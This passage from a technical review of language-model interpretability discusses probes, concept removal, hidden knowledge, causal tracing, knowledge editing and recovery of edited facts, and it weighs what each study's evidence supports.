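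The two numbers in each altered state are equal, so the old probe gives every statement the same score. However, a threshold between 1.5 and 2 on either number still classifies three of the four statements correctly. A second round would remove this remaining information about truth, along with the only remaining difference between the statements about France (1.5 and 2) and those about Italy (3.5 and 4).

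Elazar and colleagues used two controls for this kind of damage. First, they removed the same number of random directions to measure the harm from losing any information at all. Second, they gave BERT the correct labels back as extra numbers and retrained its final step. If its predictions recover, the loss of the property is enough to explain the damage.

In the main test, BERT's input included the word it had to predict, so its predictions were right 94% of the time before the researchers altered its hidden states. They altered the last layer's hidden states, which contain 768 numbers each. All figures except the number of directions are percentages.

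| Property removed | Guessing the most common label | Probe's accuracy | Directions removed | Words predicted correctly afterwards | The same, after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation (41 kinds) | 11.4 | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech (45 kinds) | 13.2 | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech (12 kinds) | 31.8 | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
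| Type of name, such as person or place | 86.1 | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes could find phrase boundaries quite well, but removing this information did no harm. Removing information about the 12 parts of speech reduced BERT's correct predictions by about a third, which is more than removing random directions can explain. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between the probe's accuracy and the damage from removal was only about 0.09. With six cases, that correlation is very uncertain, but the phrase-boundary result is enough to show that a probe can find information that BERT's final step doesn't need.

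The result for grammatical relations is much less clear. The procedure removed 738 of 768 directions, and removing that many random directions hurt BERT's predictions nearly as much. When BERT had to predict a hidden word, both kinds of removal cut its accuracy from 57% to 4.7%, so this version of the test can't show whether BERT uses grammatical relations.

The errors in the gap-filling test fit a loss of part-of-speech information. Accuracy fell from 78% to 4% on conjunctions and from 82% to 17% on determiners such as "the", but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. English has few conjunctions, so a gap that must hold a conjunction has far fewer possible answers than one that must hold a noun. In some sentences, BERT now predicted "rotate" where it had predicted "and", or "final" where it had predicted "a".

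How much a property matters also depends on the layer, and a property can become readable long before the model depends on it. BERT may stop using phrase boundaries before the last layer, since removing them harmed gap-filling most around layers 5 to 7. For parts of speech, Tenney and colleagues had found that probes improved most in the early layers of the larger BERT. In the smaller BERT, probes could easily read parts of speech in every layer when the words were visible, but removing them did the most damage in layer 11, where gap-filling accuracy fell by 41 percentage points.

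### What removal breaks and what it misses

Removing a property may hurt a model's performance for reasons other than the loss of that property. For example, Elazar and colleagues note that a word's position in the sentence correlates with its grammatical role, so deleting one partly deletes the other. When they restored the correct grammatical relations to BERT, its accuracy with visible words recovered only to 74%, which suggests that they had removed other useful information too. The altered hidden states may also be unlike any that the later layers received in training, which could make those layers fail for reasons unrelated to grammar.

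A lack of damage is also hard to interpret, because the procedure removes only what a linear probe can read. After Elazar and colleagues removed information about the 12 parts of speech from one of the first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers did only 6 to 13 points worse than usual. The later layers had evidently recovered most of the information from what was left. So even if the output stays the same, the model may have used the property in a form that the removal missed.

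### Which numbers encode a property, and which ones matter

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, compared encoding with use for individual numbers in a hidden state. They call these numbers neurons, although they are not the MLP neurons of the earlier sections. For a version of BERT trained on many languages, they ranked all 768 numbers by their importance for grammatical properties such as tense or gender, in three ways:

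- by the size of the weights in a linear probe
- by adding one number at a time to a probe that assumes each number follows a bell curve, and choosing the one that improves the probe most
- by the difference between a number's averages, for example over past-tense and present-tense words, with no probe at all

Antverg and Belinkov trained probes on only the highest-ranked numbers to see what those numbers encode. They also changed the numbers and looked at the words the model then produced to see what the model uses. A change succeeded if it altered only the intended property, as when "sleeps" becomes "slept".

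The two tests favoured different rankings. Probes given only a few numbers did best when the bell-curve method chose them, and usually did worst with the ranking by averages. But the ranking by averages did best in most of the interventions. For gender in Spanish, changing the top 50 numbers from that ranking in layer 2 changed the gender and nothing else in 37% of words. The linear probe's ranking reached 29% with 50 numbers, and the bell-curve ranking reached 25% with 80. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the information encoded in the model and the information it uses overlap but are not the same.

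The comparison isn't entirely fair, though, because the intervention shifted each number in proportion to the difference between its averages. For a property with two values, the most successful method ranks the numbers by that same difference, so it was bound to select the ones that moved furthest.

The kind of change mattered even more than the ranking. Setting the same 50 numbers to zero, instead of shifting them, made only 1% of the words wrong. In most cases, Antverg and Belinkov could set about 400 of the 768 numbers in layer 2 to zero without affecting the output. A researcher who tried only zeros might have concluded that the model didn't use these numbers. Shifting them made 49% of the Spanish words wrong, but in about a quarter of these cases it changed something else, either instead of the gender or along with it.

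### Measuring what a model leaves unsaid

These experiments test whether a hidden state affects the output. Gekhman and colleagues studied whether a model expresses the facts it encodes. They scored the same candidate answers from the model's outputs and from its hidden states. For each set of scores, they calculated a knowledge score, K, which is the share of pairs of a right and a wrong answer in which the right one scores higher.

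Suppose "Delsk" and "the city of Delsk" are right answers to a question about Marovia's capital, and "Port Anselm", "Kelm" and "Old Marov" are wrong. The table gives invented scores from three methods.

| Answer | Probability that the model writes it | Probability of "True" when asked if it is correct | Probe on the hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delsk (right) | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| the city of Delsk (right) | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
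| Port Anselm (wrong) | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Kelm (wrong) | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Old Marov (wrong) | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| K | 2/6 | 5/6 | 6/6 |

Ranking the answers by the model's probability of writing them gets two of the six pairs right. "Delsk" ranks above "Kelm" and "Old Marov", but "the city of Delsk" doesn't rank above any wrong answer. (A longer answer multiplies more probabilities together, so Gekhman and colleagues also tried a version that corrects for length.) Asking the model whether each answer is correct gets five pairs right, with the one error being that "Port Anselm" scores higher than "the city of Delsk". The probe gets all six right. On this definition, the model has hidden knowledge of Marovia's capital, because the probe on its hidden states ranks more pairs correctly than any method that uses its outputs.

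This ranking is a stricter test than judging statements one at a time. A truth probe might succeed on single statements by detecting the model's uncertainty, and a model can be uncertain about a wrong answer without encoding the right one. To get all the pairs right, a probe has to rank the right answer above every plausible alternative to the same question.

Gekhman and colleagues asked three language models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a record label or a work's author. Each model answered every question 1,000 times, and another language model marked the answers. The expected answer was missing for 64% of questions, so the researchers added it by hand. They trained a linear probe on about 2,000 other questions with the same four relations.

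The probe beat the best output-based score for every model and every relation. The gap averaged 40%, but was 57% for Gemma-2-9B and only 14% for Llama-3-8B. These figures are relative, so a rise in K from 0.50 to 0.70 would count as a 40% gap. Gekhman and colleagues suspect that the models differ because of their training data, training methods or architecture, but did not test this.

One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58. This is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 samples. When asked whether each answer was correct, it gave "True" a probability of 98% for both "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group". The probe ranked both "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo" above all four wrong answers.

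Such extreme cases, in which the probe ranked first an answer the model had never produced, made up 9% of questions. The figure is 7.2% when counting only those where the model also gave the expected answer a probability below 1%. These cases limit how much a developer can gain by using a probe to choose among a model's answers. Always taking the most probable next token gave 21.2% correct answers on average, and using the probe to choose from the 1,000 samples gave 23.7%. The probe would have reached 32.0% if the expected answer had been added to the samples by hand.

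### Recognising an answer or recalling it

A probe in this experiment assesses an answer that is already in the text, which is closer to a multiple-choice question than to an open one. People also find it easier to pick an author's name from a list than to recall it. The 9% figure comes from comparing recognition by the probe with recall by the model, so some difference would be unsurprising even if the model expressed everything it could recall.

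The 40% gap is better evidence that outputs leave something out. The best score from the outputs was always the probability of "True", which the researchers could get only by supplying the answer, as they did for the probe. Both methods therefore test recognition, and the probe of the hidden states still did better. But part of its lead may come from its training on thousands of labelled answers to similar questions, since the model had no such training for judging answers "True" or "False".

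The probe may also have ranked the right answer first by luck, especially when a question has few wrong candidates. With five wrong candidates, a probe that scored answers at random would put the right one first one time in six. Learning to favour probable answers would not have helped the probe, because it would then have put an answer that never came up in 1,000 samples near the bottom. It could have learned this shortcut from its training data, in which the right answers were the model's first choices and the wrong ones came from freer sampling.

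### Testing recall from the outside

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) separated missing facts from failures of recall without looking at hidden states, so they could include closed models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3. They built WikiProfile, a set of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia with ten questions about each, and collected about 4.5 million answers from 13 models.

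A fact counts as encoded if a model can reproduce it in its original context in at least one of two tests. In the first, the model receives the text of the article up to the answer and has to continue it. In the second, it receives the same text with a question in place of the last sentence. The model makes eight attempts at each test and passes if more than half of the gradable answers are right.

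A model counts as knowing a fact only if it correctly answers four questions about it without seeing the surrounding text. One fact in the paper is that the band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. Two direct questions, worded differently, would ask where Oasis played their first gig, and two reverse questions would ask which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk.

The strongest models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, encoded 95–98% of the facts. But without thinking (writing out intermediate steps before the answer), they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. With thinking, they still failed to recall 11–12% of the facts. Among Google's open Gemma 3 models, the share of facts that were not encoded fell from 85% in the smallest to 23% in the largest, while recall failures became more common.

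Some of the gap between encoding and recall follows from the definitions, because a model encodes a fact if it passes at least one of two tests but knows it only if it passes all four. If a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each test, it would encode 99% of the facts (1 − 0.1²) and know only 66% (0.9⁴), which is close to the real numbers. Tests on the same fact are surely not independent, but the example shows that the headline figures alone don't prove that recall is a special problem.

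The same caution applies to rare facts. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% from the least visited fifth. It recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts from the most visited pages and 63.3% of those from the least visited. Calderon and colleagues conclude that strong models usually store rare facts but have trouble retrieving them. However, a small drop in a model's chance of passing each test would also lower the share of facts that pass all four far more than the share that pass one of two.

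### The reversal curse

Comparing questions with the same pass mark avoids this problem. Berglund and colleagues found that models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often can't answer a question that starts from B, a failure known as the reversal curse. WikiProfile shows a milder version in current models. Without thinking, GPT-5 answered 82.9% of direct questions and 74.0% of reverse questions well enough to pass, counting only facts it encoded. Twelve of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions.

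When Calderon and colleagues turned the questions into multiple choice, with three wrong options each, the disadvantage on reverse questions disappeared. Nine models did better on reverse questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. If the models had learned the link between the band and the club in only one direction, they should have struggled with the reverse questions in this format too. The researchers infer that the models have the link in both directions but can't always recall the answer when the question runs against the order of the original text.

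A model can also answer a multiple-choice question correctly by ruling out the wrong options. If the wrong options were easier to rule out for reverse questions, the scores could hide a real gap in what the models had learned. That would also explain the otherwise puzzling result that nine models did better on reverse questions.

### Could the right context bring out hidden facts?

Models built to think before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts they encoded but could not recall directly, compared with at most about 20% of the facts they did not encode. Thinking helped most where recall had been weakest. For GPT-5, it reduced the difference between direct and reverse questions from nine percentage points to two.

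Calderon and colleagues considered three reasons for this. Thinking might make the answers more varied, so that one of them is more likely to be right, but the models' answers became more consistent. It might let a model derive the fact from other facts, but these facts need no chain of reasoning. They therefore favour the third explanation, that thinking helps a model retrieve what it has stored. A model might also list possible answers while thinking and then recognise the right one, in which case the test would measure recognition rather than recall.

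They suggest that hidden knowledge may be a similar case. A fact that seems readable only from the hidden states may come out in words once the model gets the right context. In the terms used earlier, it would be a fact that nobody had yet elicited. The suggestion is plausible because Gekhman and colleagues used only one wording of each question. Their 1,000 samples give a good idea of how the model responds to that wording, but not of how it would respond to another.

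However, Calderon and colleagues tested different facts and different models, so they haven't shown that any of the answers in the 9% would appear in this way. One could test this by putting the surrounding Wikipedia text before each of those questions, with a control for the chance that the passage just makes the answer easier to guess. If the model then produced the answer, and the control ruled out guessing, its knowledge had only been hard to elicit. If the answer still didn't appear, there would be a better case that the fact can be decoded but not expressed.

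### Facts that a model saw once

A model may fail on a rare fact because the fact was never in its training data. To rule this out in *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) used the OLMo 2 models, whose training data is public. They searched the data for the names of people, places and other entities, and wrote multiple-choice questions from the passages they found. The table compares entities that appeared very often with those that appeared once.

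| | Questions answered correctly, frequent (%) | Questions answered correctly, seen once (%) | Probe's score, frequent (%) | Probe's score, seen once (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 7 billion parameters | 86.5 | 53.6 | 82.3 | 84.3 |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion parameters | 92.2 | 68.2 | 72.3 | 84.3 |

The probe's score measures how well a linear probe separates right from wrong answers. Ye and colleagues warn that this score is not directly comparable with accuracy. The difference between 84 and 54 therefore doesn't measure hidden knowledge. The results on the rare entities are more informative. The smaller model's accuracy fell by 33 percentage points on them, while the probe did no worse.

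They describe this as a failure to recall facts that the model can recognise. But a model that answers a multiple-choice question only has to recognise the answer, so their results don't separate recognition from recall. The results do suggest that the small model fails to express some information that a probe can read. The larger model expressed more of it. The search for names also found only exact matches, so a fact "seen once" may have appeared elsewhere in other words.

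The models also judged whether their own answers were right. On questions about academic texts from the training data, the smaller model judged correctly 28% of the time. It would have scored about 24% by rejecting every answer, since 76% of its answers were right. The probe scored 80% on the same material, so the hidden states contained information about correctness that the model's verdicts did not reflect. The larger model's verdicts were right 84% of the time, and the probe scored 71%. On events after the end of its training, the larger model's verdicts were right about 54% of the time, close to chance.

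### What makes information reportable

None of this explains why a model can report only some of the information in its hidden states. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this limit to one in people, who can describe a mental image or a shopping plan but not how their brains adjust their posture. The research behind it, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), introduces the Jacobian lens, a method for finding the concepts that a model is ready to put into words.

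The lens needs no labelled examples. For each layer ℓ, the researchers calculate how a small change in a token's hidden state would affect the final hidden states at that token and all later ones. They average the result over 1,000 prompts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

To read a hidden state h from layer ℓ, they compute

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

where norm is the model's usual rescaling step and W_U contains the vectors for all the tokens in its vocabulary. The result is a ranking of the words that this hidden state tends to make the model produce, now or later.

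Averaging effects across prompts separates reportable information from information that a probe can only decode. Suppose that moving the hidden state in some direction raises the score of "Delsk" by 2 in one prompt and lowers it by 2 in another. The average effect is zero, so the lens does not detect that direction, even if a probe could read the capital from it. A direction that raises the score by 1 in both prompts has an average effect of 1, so the lens detects it.

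The researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. It wrote the numbers, while the lens showed words such as "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the reply. Only a few of the lens's directions are strongly active at a time, and most of what the model represents lies outside them. When the researchers suppressed these directions, the model could still write fluently and understand its input, but struggled with more complex reasoning. So a model can use information that it cannot report.

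The researchers chose the directions for their effect on the model's words, so it is unsurprising that the model can report what they contain. The same directions also matter for reasoning, which is more informative because the method doesn't guarantee it. The researchers regard the lens as an incomplete approximation. Its results are mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers, and its basic form covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, which would exclude "Port Anselm" and probably "Volvo Buses". The lens also shows words rather than facts, so "Delsk" might appear without any sign that the model treats it as the capital.

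Even so, the lens could help distinguish recall from recognition. Sometimes a probe ranks the right answer first, but the model never writes it. In these cases, researchers could apply the lens to the last token of the question, before anyone has supplied the answers that the probe later ranks. If the right answer appeared there, the model would have recalled it but not written it. If it appeared only after someone had supplied it, the probe's success would look more like recognition.

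## Does an intervention show where a fact is stored?

Switching off, restoring or rewriting a component can show that a model uses it to produce an answer. It does not show that the component stores the fact, though many researchers draw that conclusion. A dimmer switch affects whether someone can read a page, but it contains none of the text. To store the capital of Marovia, a component would need parameters that supply "Delsk" in particular, not just parameters that make some answer more or less likely.

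If causal tracing finds the layers where a model stores a fact, those layers should also be the best place to change that fact. Researchers can test this prediction.

### Comparing traces with edits

Meng and colleagues found that, on average across many facts, restoring the middle MLP modules had the largest effects and ROME edits to the middle layers also worked well. But these averages can match even if the trace for a particular fact doesn't help predict where to edit that fact. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) therefore compared tracing effects with editing success fact by fact.

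They used GPT-J, which has 28 layers, and 652 facts from CounterFact that it completed correctly. For each fact, they ran causal tracing on five neighbouring MLP modules at a time and divided the indirect effect by the total effect, which gives the share of the lost probability that the modules brought back. For each layer, they kept the largest effect at any token. They then used ROME to insert a false answer, and repeated the edit at nine different layers. The success of an edit is

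rewrite score = (P_after − P_before) / (1 − P_before)

where P is the probability of the false answer. If an edit raises this probability from 0.02 to 0.51, it covers half the possible distance and scores 0.5.

ROME and MEMIT usually edit GPT-J somewhere in layers 4 to 9, but for many facts the largest tracing effects were in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. Edits to layer 6 still had an average score of 99%. Facts with a larger tracing effect at layer 6 were slightly harder to edit there, with a correlation of −0.13 between tracing effect and edit score. In most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

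Hase and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in rewrite scores they could predict from the tracing effect and from the choice of layer.

| Information used for the prediction | Variation explained (%) |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6 |
| Edited layer | 94.7 |
| Both | 94.8 |

These figures exaggerate the contrast. ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer except the last, so most of the variation probably comes from the difference between the last layer and the others, leaving very little for the tracing effect to explain. However, Hase and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they scored the edits on reworded prompts or neighbouring subjects, used GPT-2 XL or a different set of facts, or replaced causal tracing with a method that sets representations to zero.

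### Erasing, strengthening and forcing a fact

Inserting a false fact may have little to do with where the true one is stored. One might expect a trace to be more useful for erasing a fact, since an editor has to find the fact before deleting it. Hase and colleagues tested erasure and three other variants of the editing task. Their example prompt is "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in".

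| Task | Aim of the edit |
|---|---|
| Error injection (the original task) | Make "Sweden" more probable |
| Tracing reversal | Bring back the answer that the model gave when noise hid the subject |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" less probable |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more probable |
| Fact forcing | Make "Spain" more probable even when noise hides the subject |

They tried each task with ROME, with MEMIT, and with limited further training of one or five layers. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left far more for the tracing effect to explain than before. The tracing effect still added at most 3.2 percentage points, so knowing a fact's trace was almost no help, even for erasing that fact.

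The relationship was clearest for fact forcing with further training, where the trace added about three points. This task has little practical use, but it resembles causal tracing most closely, since both involve recovering the right answer from a noisy subject. Even for this task, an editor would do better to ignore the trace and always choose a layer in the early to middle range.

Hase and colleagues conclude that causal tracing doesn't show which layer to edit. Their evidence covers short English prompts and two models with at most 6 billion parameters, so the relationship between tracing results and editing success could differ in larger models or for other kinds of knowledge.

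### Storing a fact and overriding it

An edit can succeed far from the fact if it overrides the old answer instead of replacing it. Suppose that layer 5 adds 2 to the score of "Delsk", layer 17 adds 4, and "Port Anselm" has a score of 3. "Delsk" then leads by 6 to 3 and has a probability of 95%. An edit to layer 6 that adds 6 to the score of "Port Anselm" reverses the odds, although layer 17 still contributes as much to "Delsk" as before. (In a real model, the edit would also affect what the later layers compute.)

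Hase and colleagues propose this explanation, writing that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They admit that this would be surprising, because swapping a transformer's layers badly damages it, so layers are not generally interchangeable. The mismatch would also be less puzzling if a model could retrieve the same fact in several ways.

Defenders of causal tracing can reasonably reply that an edit may override a fact from somewhere other than where it is stored, so the edit's success there doesn't show that the trace was wrong. Hase and colleagues agree that causal tracing shows where hidden states carry information about the answer, whereas editing shows where changing the parameters has the desired effect. They also credit tracing with drawing attention to the last token of the subject, where ROME works better than at other tokens.

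But if edits can work where the fact isn't stored, ROME's success in the middle layers is no longer good evidence that the model stores facts there. Causal tracing can't show this by itself either, because it restores activations, not parameters. An MLP module's output may contain information that the module retrieved from its own weights, or information that earlier layers supplied and the module only transformed.

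### Do attention heads store facts too?

The evidence that MLP modules store facts comes mostly from a few older models. In *Balancing Knowledge Updates*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied causal tracing to Qwen2.5-7B with 1,000 prompts. Restoring MLP modules had the largest effect in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, much as in GPT-2 XL. But restoring attention modules also had a strong effect in roughly the first five layers, at both the middle and last tokens of the subject.

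Liu and colleagues infer that attention stores facts as well. This is possible in principle, because an attention head's parameters transform whatever it copies. A head that copied from "Needle" could add a vector that favours "Seattle". Their editor, IntAttn-Edit, changes attention and MLP weights together. After 500 edits to Qwen2.5-7B on one benchmark, the model gave the new answer in 92.1% of cases with IntAttn-Edit and 91.1% with MEMIT. The gain is small, and even a large one would not have shown that the old facts were in the attention weights, given the results on overriding.

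*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models with three kinds of intervention. In the Qwen models, restoring early attention at the subject's last token had a large effect, as Liu and colleagues had found. Choe, Cho and colleagues then restored a hidden state but kept one module's output corrupted, and measured how much of the benefit of restoring the state was lost. The table shows the results for the layers where each module's effects were most concentrated.

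| Model | Benefit lost with corrupted attention (%) | Benefit lost with corrupted MLP modules (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3 | 69.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.8 | 89.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.3 | 83.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1 | 83.6 |

In the Qwen models, this test shows a large effect for MLP modules and almost none for attention. For the third intervention, Choe and colleagues set the output of five neighbouring layers to zero at the last token of the subject, and counted how many of the model's 50 most probable words were related to the subject. Doing this to early attention in Qwen2.5-1.5B sharply reduced the number, which again suggested that attention mattered more.

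Choe and colleagues trust the third test most. They suggest that information can flow around a corrupted attention layer, so the second test underestimates attention's role. But blocking attention could also impair recall for a reason unrelated to storage. If early heads combine "Space" and "Needle" into one name, a model without them can't identify which building the prompt is about, wherever it stores the facts. Choe and colleagues themselves suspect that how a model splits names into tokens may help explain the difference between Qwen and the others.

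The pattern also doesn't follow model families neatly. Blocking early attention hurt Llama-3.2-3B too, and one of the larger Qwen-based models gave inconsistent results. These studies show that early attention influences factual recall in several newer models, but not yet that the early attention parameters contain the facts. Different tests on the same model also disagree, which is a reason not to rely on any single kind of intervention.

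### Neurons that matter for almost every fact

The difference between influence and storage is easiest to see when a component affects many unrelated facts. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) studied the last MLP module of GPT-2 Small, a model with 12 layers and 124 million parameters. He identified 27 of the module's 3,072 neurons as a routing system that adjusts predictions according to how predictable the text is. Some of these neurons make common words such as "the" and "in" more probable, and others make unsuitable candidates less probable.

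Balogh then repeated the search for knowledge neurons on 20 factual prompts and took the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each. On average, 7.3 of these 20 belonged to the routing system, compared with about 0.18 if 20 neurons were chosen at random. Eight neurons each appeared in the lists for 16 to 19 of the 20 prompts. A neuron that stored the capital of France should not also rank among the highest for the chemical symbol for gold.

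He next set each prompt's top 20 neurons to zero. The right answer's probability rose by 8.0 percentage points on average, though it should have fallen if those neurons held the fact. It rose for 17 prompts, by up to 24.3 points, stayed about the same for two, and fell by 2.1 points for one. Balogh's explanation is that the neurons make common words more probable, which is usually right in ordinary text but makes the right answer less probable when the next word should be a name.

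Twenty prompts are a small sample, but the direction of the effect is fairly clear. If each prompt were equally likely to go up or down, 17 or more rises out of 20 would happen less than once in 700 tries. The size of the average effect is much less certain, because the individual results vary widely and Balogh didn't draw the prompts at random from a large set of facts. A larger test with 160 prompts supports the same conclusion. He ranked words by the summed contributions of the neurons outside the routing system, and the right answer reached the top ten for only 18 prompts. For the capital of France, "Paris" ranked 6,092nd by this measure but fifth in the whole model's output.

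The result of the zeroing experiment is also a little odd. In the original method, a high score for a neuron means that the right answer would lose probability without it. Balogh's ranking may have included neurons with large negative scores, which the original search would have rejected, or the neurons may behave differently when all 20 are off at once.

Dai and colleagues had found almost no overlap in BERT between the neurons identified for facts with different relations. But they searched every layer and filtered the neurons much more strictly than Balogh, who looked at one layer and kept 20 neurons per prompt. Balogh leaves open whether the neurons in BERT store facts.

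Balogh's results are good evidence that a search for influential neurons can return neurons that don't store the fact, but much weaker evidence about where GPT-2 Small does store it. He argues that the knowledge reaches the last layer through attention, but MLP modules in earlier layers also add to the hidden state. His suggestion that ROME edits change routing rather than facts goes well beyond his evidence, because ROME edits the middle layers and he found no similar routing system in any of the other 11 layers.

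A more direct test of storage is to move the content. If a set of neurons holds "Paris", copying their activations from the prompt about France into the one about Germany should make "Paris" a more probable answer to the second prompt. Balogh tried this with the top 20 neurons for five pairs of countries, and the probability of the copied capital changed by less than 0.02 percentage points. He notes that five pairs are too few to settle much, but the result agrees with the other results.

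### Does the rest of the model's knowledge follow the edit?

Researchers have also studied how an edit affects answers to other prompts. If the edit replaces a stored fact, answers that depend on that fact should change too. For example, after an edit that makes Port Anselm the capital of Marovia, the model should give a different answer when asked which river runs through Marovia's capital. Niu and colleagues' reversed prompts were a simple test of this kind.

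Two earlier benchmarks tested the consequences of edits more systematically. MQuAKE (2023) uses questions that require several steps of reasoning, at least one of which depends on an edited fact. RippleEdits (2024) checks whether an edit changes the related facts it should and leaves others alone. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (Baser, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) cites work on such ripple effects as evidence that edits can have unintended consequences.

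Editing a fact in a newer model still often fails to correct the answers that depend on it. Liu and colleagues measured portability, the accuracy of an edited model on questions related to the edit. After 100 MEMIT edits, Qwen2.5-7B gave the new answer to 95.4% of the edited questions but answered only 53.9% of the related ones correctly. Their own editing method did only about one percentage point better on the related questions.

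As with the reversed prompts, a failure on a related question doesn't prove that the edit missed the stored fact. The model may have learned a direct link between Marovia and the river that runs through Delsk, which an edit to the capital would not change. Such tests are better evidence that a model's knowledge is not one connected record than of where any part of it is stored.

### Edits that hold only on the surface

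A simpler test is to ask the edited model to choose between the old answer and the new one. In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran this test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct after using AlphaEdit and two other weight-editing methods, RLEdit and UltraEdit, to correct 1,000 of its answers. The table shows how often each edited model gave the new answer in its own words, and how often it picked that answer from a list when told to rely on its own memory.

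| Model | Wrote the new answer (%) | Chose the new answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 18.1 | 33.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 78.0 | 79.4 |
| RLEdit | 72.5 | 41.9 |
| UltraEdit | 58.5 | 37.3 |

AlphaEdit did about equally well on both tests. With RLEdit and UltraEdit, the model often wrote the new answer but chose the old one when it was given both as options. Gu and colleagues call this surface compliance. When the model could also answer that it was uncertain, the versions edited with these two methods did that much more often than the unedited model, and they chose the new answer less often.

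Surface compliance is therefore a weakness of particular methods, not of every edit. It may also occur when an edit has changed what the model stores, but only for a narrow range of prompts. Adding a list of options changes the prompt, which may change the activations that trigger the edit.

Gu and colleagues also edited the same facts three times, first inserting the correct answers, then replacing them with false ones, and then putting the correct ones back. With AlphaEdit, the model chose the correct answer 79.4% of the time after the first round but 56.8% after the third. The other methods didn't return to their first-round levels either. If each edit had fully replaced the last, the third round should have restored the results of the first. Traces of the earlier edits may have remained, but repeated editing also damages a model's general abilities, which could also explain the lower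 scores.

### Bringing the old answer back

The clearest evidence that an edit hasn't erased a fact would be getting the old answer back without changing the edited weights. Baser and colleagues tried this with a learned prompt made of free vectors, as in OptiPrompt. Their prompt is a prefix of 16 vectors placed before the question. For each edited model, they trained one prefix on 1,000 edited facts to make the model prefer the original answers, then tested it on 1,000 other edited facts.

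The experiments used five editing methods on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A recovery counts as successful if the edited model's top prediction with the prefix matches the unedited model's top prediction without it. After MEMIT edits, the prefix succeeded for 79% of the test facts in GPT-2 XL, 80% in GPT-J and 84% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Prefixes made of ordinary tokens succeeded in 46% to 50% of cases.

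The structure of an edit helps explain how a prefix could do this. MEMIT adds a change Δ to the original matrix W, so for a key k the edited module produces

(W + Δ)k = Wk + Δk

The prefix doesn't change W or Δ, but it can change k. If an edit responds to the key (1, 0), a prefix that turns this key into (0.2, 0.98) reduces the edit's contribution to about a fifth. Baser and colleagues measured the size of Δk and found that their prefixes reduced it by 64% to 87%. The reduction can't be the whole explanation, because it was similar for facts that they recovered and facts that they didn't. The model must also produce the original answer, either through what W still contributes or through other layers.

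Like OptiPrompt's vectors, these prefixes could have learned which answers are common for a relation. They are also much larger, with more than 65,000 adjustable numbers in GPT-J. Baser and colleagues found that their prefixes also helped unedited models. Prefixes trained on MEMIT edits raised the share of correct answers from 33.0% to 58.9% in the unedited GPT-J and from 52.8% to 77.3% in the unedited Llama model. So the prefixes either improve recall in general or add some information of their own, rather than only undoing an edit.

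The recovery measure also compares predictions without checking whether they are true. The unedited GPT-2 XL answered only 21.7% of the factual prompts correctly, so many of its recovered predictions may not have been facts it knew. An experiment with prefixes trained on a random network, like the one Zhong and colleagues ran for OptiPrompt, would show how much the prefixes supply on their own.

Still, the prefixes probably didn't supply all the answers themselves. They had to recover the unedited model's predictions for facts left out of their training, and an answer that is merely common for a relation would often be wrong. Baser and colleagues also cite their earlier work, which recovered old answers without a trained prefix by splitting the question into tokens differently. The best reading is that MEMIT suppressed many of the original answers without erasing them. The results don't show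 where the original answers survived, and Baser and colleagues don't claim that any particular internal representation remained intact.

### Matching the claim to the intervention

How much an intervention can show about storage depends on what the researcher changes and which alternatives the result rules out.

| Intervention and result | What it supports | What could still be true |
|---|---|---|
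| Zeroing a component makes the answer less probable | The component influences the answer | It performs a general function, such as favouring names over common words |
| Restoring one internal state brings the answer back | The state carries information that the model needs | Other parameters supplied the information |
| Copying a state from another prompt produces that prompt's answer | The state carries information about a specific answer or subject | The model retrieved the answer earlier, or will retrieve it later |
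| Rewriting weights produces a new answer in many wordings | These weights can determine the answer | The original fact is elsewhere, and the edit overrides it |
| The old answer returns while the edit is still in place | The edit did not fully erase the fact | The prompt supplied part of the answer |

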